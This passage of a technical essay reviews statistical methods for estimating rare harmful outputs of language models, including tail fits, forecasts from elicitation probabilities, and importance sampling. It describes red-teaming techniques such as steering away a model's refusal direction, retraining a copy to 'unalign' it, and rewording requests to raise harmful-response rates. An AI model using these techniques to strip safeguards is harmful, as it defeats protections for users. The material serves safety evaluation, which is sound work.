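The parameter σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and ξ equals the tail index γ from earlier. When ξ is negative, scores cannot exceed u − σ/ξ. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). *Estimation of tail risk measures in finance* (2024) prefers the threshold method to fitting the maxima of successive blocks of data, because the threshold method uses every extreme value.

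Let ζ be the share of scores above u. For α below ζ, the formula gives

VaR(α) = u + (σ/ξ) × [(ζ/α)^ξ − 1],

CVaR(α) = VaR(α) + [σ + ξ(VaR(α) − u)] / (1 − ξ).

The second line follows from two facts in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (2018). First, scores above a higher threshold v also follow a generalized Pareto distribution, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). Second, the average excess over v is that scale divided by 1 − ξ. As with the tail index, the average is finite only if ξ is below 1. *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (2025) treats the first fact, threshold stability, as the basis for extrapolating beyond the data.

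Suppose 50 of 1,000 test sessions cause losses above $10,000, and the fitted scale is $2,000. Then ζ = 0.05 and, in thousands of dollars, u = 10 and σ = 2. The table gives CVaR in the same units for four values of ξ.

| Shape ξ | CVaR, worst 1% | CVaR, worst one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 14.0 | 19.0 |
| 0 | 15.2 | 33.6 |
| 0.2 | 17.2 | 108.8 |
| 0.4 | 20.9 | 637 |

Fifty scores above the threshold are too few to distinguish these rows reliably. The usual estimate of ξ has a standard error of (1 + ξ)/√50, or 0.17 at ξ = 0.2, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.53. This uncertainty matters little for the worst 1%, where the test has ten sessions, but for the worst millionth the answer could be $20,000 or more than $600,000. A lower threshold would include more scores and reduce the standard error, but the formula would fit them less well. A report of such an extrapolation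 should give the whole interval.

### Forecasts from the ten largest probabilities

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied extreme value theory to chatbots. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows a given behaviour in response to that query. A test normally records only whether each response was harmful, so queries with elicitation probabilities of one in 1,000 and one in a billion would usually both pass, even though the first is a million times more likely to produce the harmful behaviour.

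Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). This stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, with dangerous queries still at the top.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of queries lies above each.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share, as a function of ψ.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment, and convert the score there back to a probability.

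Fitting a straight line amounts to assuming ξ = 0 for ψ. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies the worst query's −ln p by the same factor. For example, if one test query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴, the factor is 4/6. The forecast p is then 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

Most of the experiments used queries that a language model wrote to extract information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of the probability of any harmful answer. When they used a test of 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were that accurate and the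 average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with an average error of 2.4 for a method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

If 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude and the overall average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Jones and colleagues warn that a forecast from ten values is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test set. When they forecast how often queries would exceed a given elicitation probability, the average error was 0.80 orders of magnitude for single test sets and 0.38 after they averaged forecasts over many test sets. A developer with only one test set can't average this way. They also warn that a small test may not reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. Their deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as their tests,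 and the queries in both came from the same source.

A later test on more varied prompts produced worse forecasts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a deployment of 2,050.

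They trace the error to three sources. Chance variation among the highest test scores usually raises the forecast, which may explain why only 34% of Jones and colleagues' worst-case forecasts were too low. Curvature in the tail can raise or lower it. A rare, dangerous kind of input that appears in deployment but not in the test always lowers it. If one prompt in 10,000 is this kind of input, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, while a million prompts in deployment contain about 100.

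If the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones, fitting a better line to the test scores can't fix this. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model so that its highest risk scores follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of about 60 in a game where a chatbot guards a password and 14 in a simple simulated maze with traps. A high forecast from the straight-line method is a good reason to delay a release, but a low one is weak evidence about kinds of input that the test didn't contain.

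### Sampling from an altered model

A team with access to the model can also make the rare output common and then correct for having done so. This technique, importance sampling, draws responses from an altered model that misbehaves more often. It weights each harmful response by how much less likely the original model was to produce it:

estimated rate = (1/N) Σ [p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)] × h(yᵢ).

Here p is the probability of response yᵢ under the original model, q is its probability under the altered model, and h is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise.

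For example, a prompt might have only two harmful responses, A and B. The original model gives A with probability 0.00008 and B with probability 0.00002, a total rate of one in 10,000. An altered model gives them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, so half of its responses are harmful. Each harmful response has a weight of 0.0002, so the weighted average is 0.0001, the original rate. A few dozen samples from the altered model are enough for a good estimate, whereas 500 samples from the original model would usually contain no harmful responses.

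The correction works badly if the altered model often produces some harmful responses but rarely produces others. If it gives A with probability 0.5 but B with only 0.0001, then 500 samples miss B about 95% of the time, and the estimate is typically 0.00008. In the other 5%, a single B adds 0.0004, which makes the estimate nearly five times the true value. If the altered model never produces B, the estimate always omits B's probability.

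In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made the altered model by steering, which means changing the model's internal activations as it generates text. They weakened the direction in those activations associated with refusing a request. To keep the weights stable, they also mixed in the original model's word choices or switched back to the original model after the first few tokens.

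Angell and colleagues began with 313 openly harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose its most likely next token, but 74.0% got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random tries. Importance sampling matched the rates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they report estimating rates of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. The comparison is weak for rates that low, because 10,000 ordinary samples contain only one harmful answer on average. It also left out requests for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answers.

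The rate of harmful responses to one prompt is a poor predictor of the rate for a slightly different prompt. When another model reworded the requests without trying to make them more effective, the estimated risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose from about one in 8 million to 28%. Picking the worst of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such jumps, but ordinary sampling showed the same pattern. With 100 tries each, 61% of a subset of 100 requests produced harmful responses in their worst rewording, compared with 11% in the original wording.

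The method requires the model's weights and examples of the unwanted behaviour. It also inherits the errors of its automatic judge.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate even rarer events without needing examples of them. They retrain a copy of the model using a signal that rises as the model gets closer to producing the event, such as the probability of a particular word. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the training procedure strengthens this penalty when the importance weights become too uneven.

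They tested this on events whose rates they could establish independently, mostly whether a given word appears in a short continuation. At each step a model assigns a probability to every word, including those it doesn't choose, so adding up these probabilities over many ordinary runs gives accurate rates down to 10⁻⁹. With GPT-2 Small, 50-token continuations and event rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, about 1,100 samples put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true rate. Ordinary sampling needed 92 million samples to do the same. Including the computation used to train the copy, the method needed about 950 times less computation than ordinary sampling.

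Several conditions reduce or reverse this saving:

- The copy may learn some ways of reaching the event and neglect others, as with response B. Yang and colleagues stress that even weights do not prove good coverage, because the missing responses don't appear in the sample.
- The training signal may favour only part of the event. A word's own probability is almost a perfect signal, but nothing so direct exists for "the agent deleted the only copy of a file".
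- Gains were smaller on Gemma-2, the larger of the two models, and for events that required several words. For the rarest set of three words in any order, computation fell by a factor of only 11.
- Training costs too much for common events. For one three-word sequence with a rate of 0.26%, the method took about 60 times as much computation as ordinary sampling.

Both methods hold the prompt fixed, so their rates describe the possible outcomes of one request. Estimating the rate for a deployment also requires a representative set of prompts. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in place of the fixed sentences in Jones and colleagues' forecasts. This would at least measure harm more directly.

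### Probability and severity

In an event rate, a mildly rude reply and a working recipe for a poison each count as one event. CVaR also depends on how severe the events are. As in the earlier database example, if an event with probability p below α causes average harm H and everything else is harmless, CVaR(α) is pH/α. At p = one in a million and α = one in 100,000, raising the average loss from $1,000 to $1 million raises CVaR from $100 to $100,000. A hundredfold improvement in the estimate of p is therefore of limited use if the estimate of H could be off by a factor of 1,000.

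To estimate severity as well as frequency, a method needs a graded score for each response. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) provides a general framework for this. The analyst chooses a number to measure on every response, estimates its whole distribution, and then reads the extreme responses to learn what they have in common.

The second stage repeatedly cuts a response at a random point and has the model write a new ending. A rule for keeping or discarding the new version makes extreme scores more common. Umbrella sampling runs this procedure at several strengths and combines the results by reweighting. The procedure doesn't require the model's weights.

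Dorman and colleagues tested the method on a small model trained on children's stories, measuring the reading difficulty of its output. With about the same number of generated tokens as ordinary sampling, the method reached parts of the distribution orders of magnitude rarer. Doubling the run length still changed some tail estimates by nearly 100%, so only their order of magnitude is reliable. Many of the hardest texts repeated one syllable dozens of times, and Dorman and colleagues suggest that counting repeated tokens, which takes little compute, could catch these texts early. When Yang and colleagues ran the method on their word events, it found no occurrences of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

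Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, vary the prompt instead. Their system, RARETRAP, generates random prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, searches for variations whose responses are at least as severe, and repeats. If three rounds each keep the top 10% of prompts, and 30% of the final prompts pass the target level, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3 = 0.0003. They used it to estimate the probability of very long and very repetitive responses, with as few as 200 evaluations. But the random prompts come from an artificial distribution, so Eshra and colleagues present the results as a common standard for comparing models, not as rates in deployment.

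| Method | What it estimates | Does it give a CVaR? |
|---|---|---|
| 3/n rule | Upper limit on a rate | Only an upper limit, if harm has a known maximum |
| Generalized Pareto fit | Tail of a score | Yes, if ξ is below 1 |
| Jones and colleagues | Highest elicitation probability, share of queries above a level, chance of at least one failure | No |
| Angell and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | Rate for one prompt | No |
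| Dorman and colleagues | Distribution of a score for one prompt | Not reported, but the distribution allows it |
| Eshra and colleagues | Probability of exceeding a severity level | Not reported, but estimates at many levels would allow it |

Dorman and colleagues capped reading difficulty at 15, so a CVaR computed from their published distribution would understate the difficulty of the worst texts. The line that Jones and colleagues fit could also give an average over the most dangerous queries, but that average would measure the probability of failure, not the harm.

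Importance sampling can estimate a CVaR if the judge returns a severity sᵢ instead of a yes or no. With wᵢ = p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ), the minimisation formula becomes

CVaR(α) ≈ the minimum over λ of λ + (1/(Nα)) × Σ wᵢ max(sᵢ − λ, 0).

Good coverage then matters even more. Suppose response A in the earlier example has a severity of 1 and response B has a severity of 100. At α = one in 10,000, the true CVaR is (0.00008 × 1 + 0.00002 × 100)/0.0001 = 20.8. A sample that misses B typically underestimates the rate by 20%, but it gives a CVaR of about 0.8, which is 1/26 of the true value.
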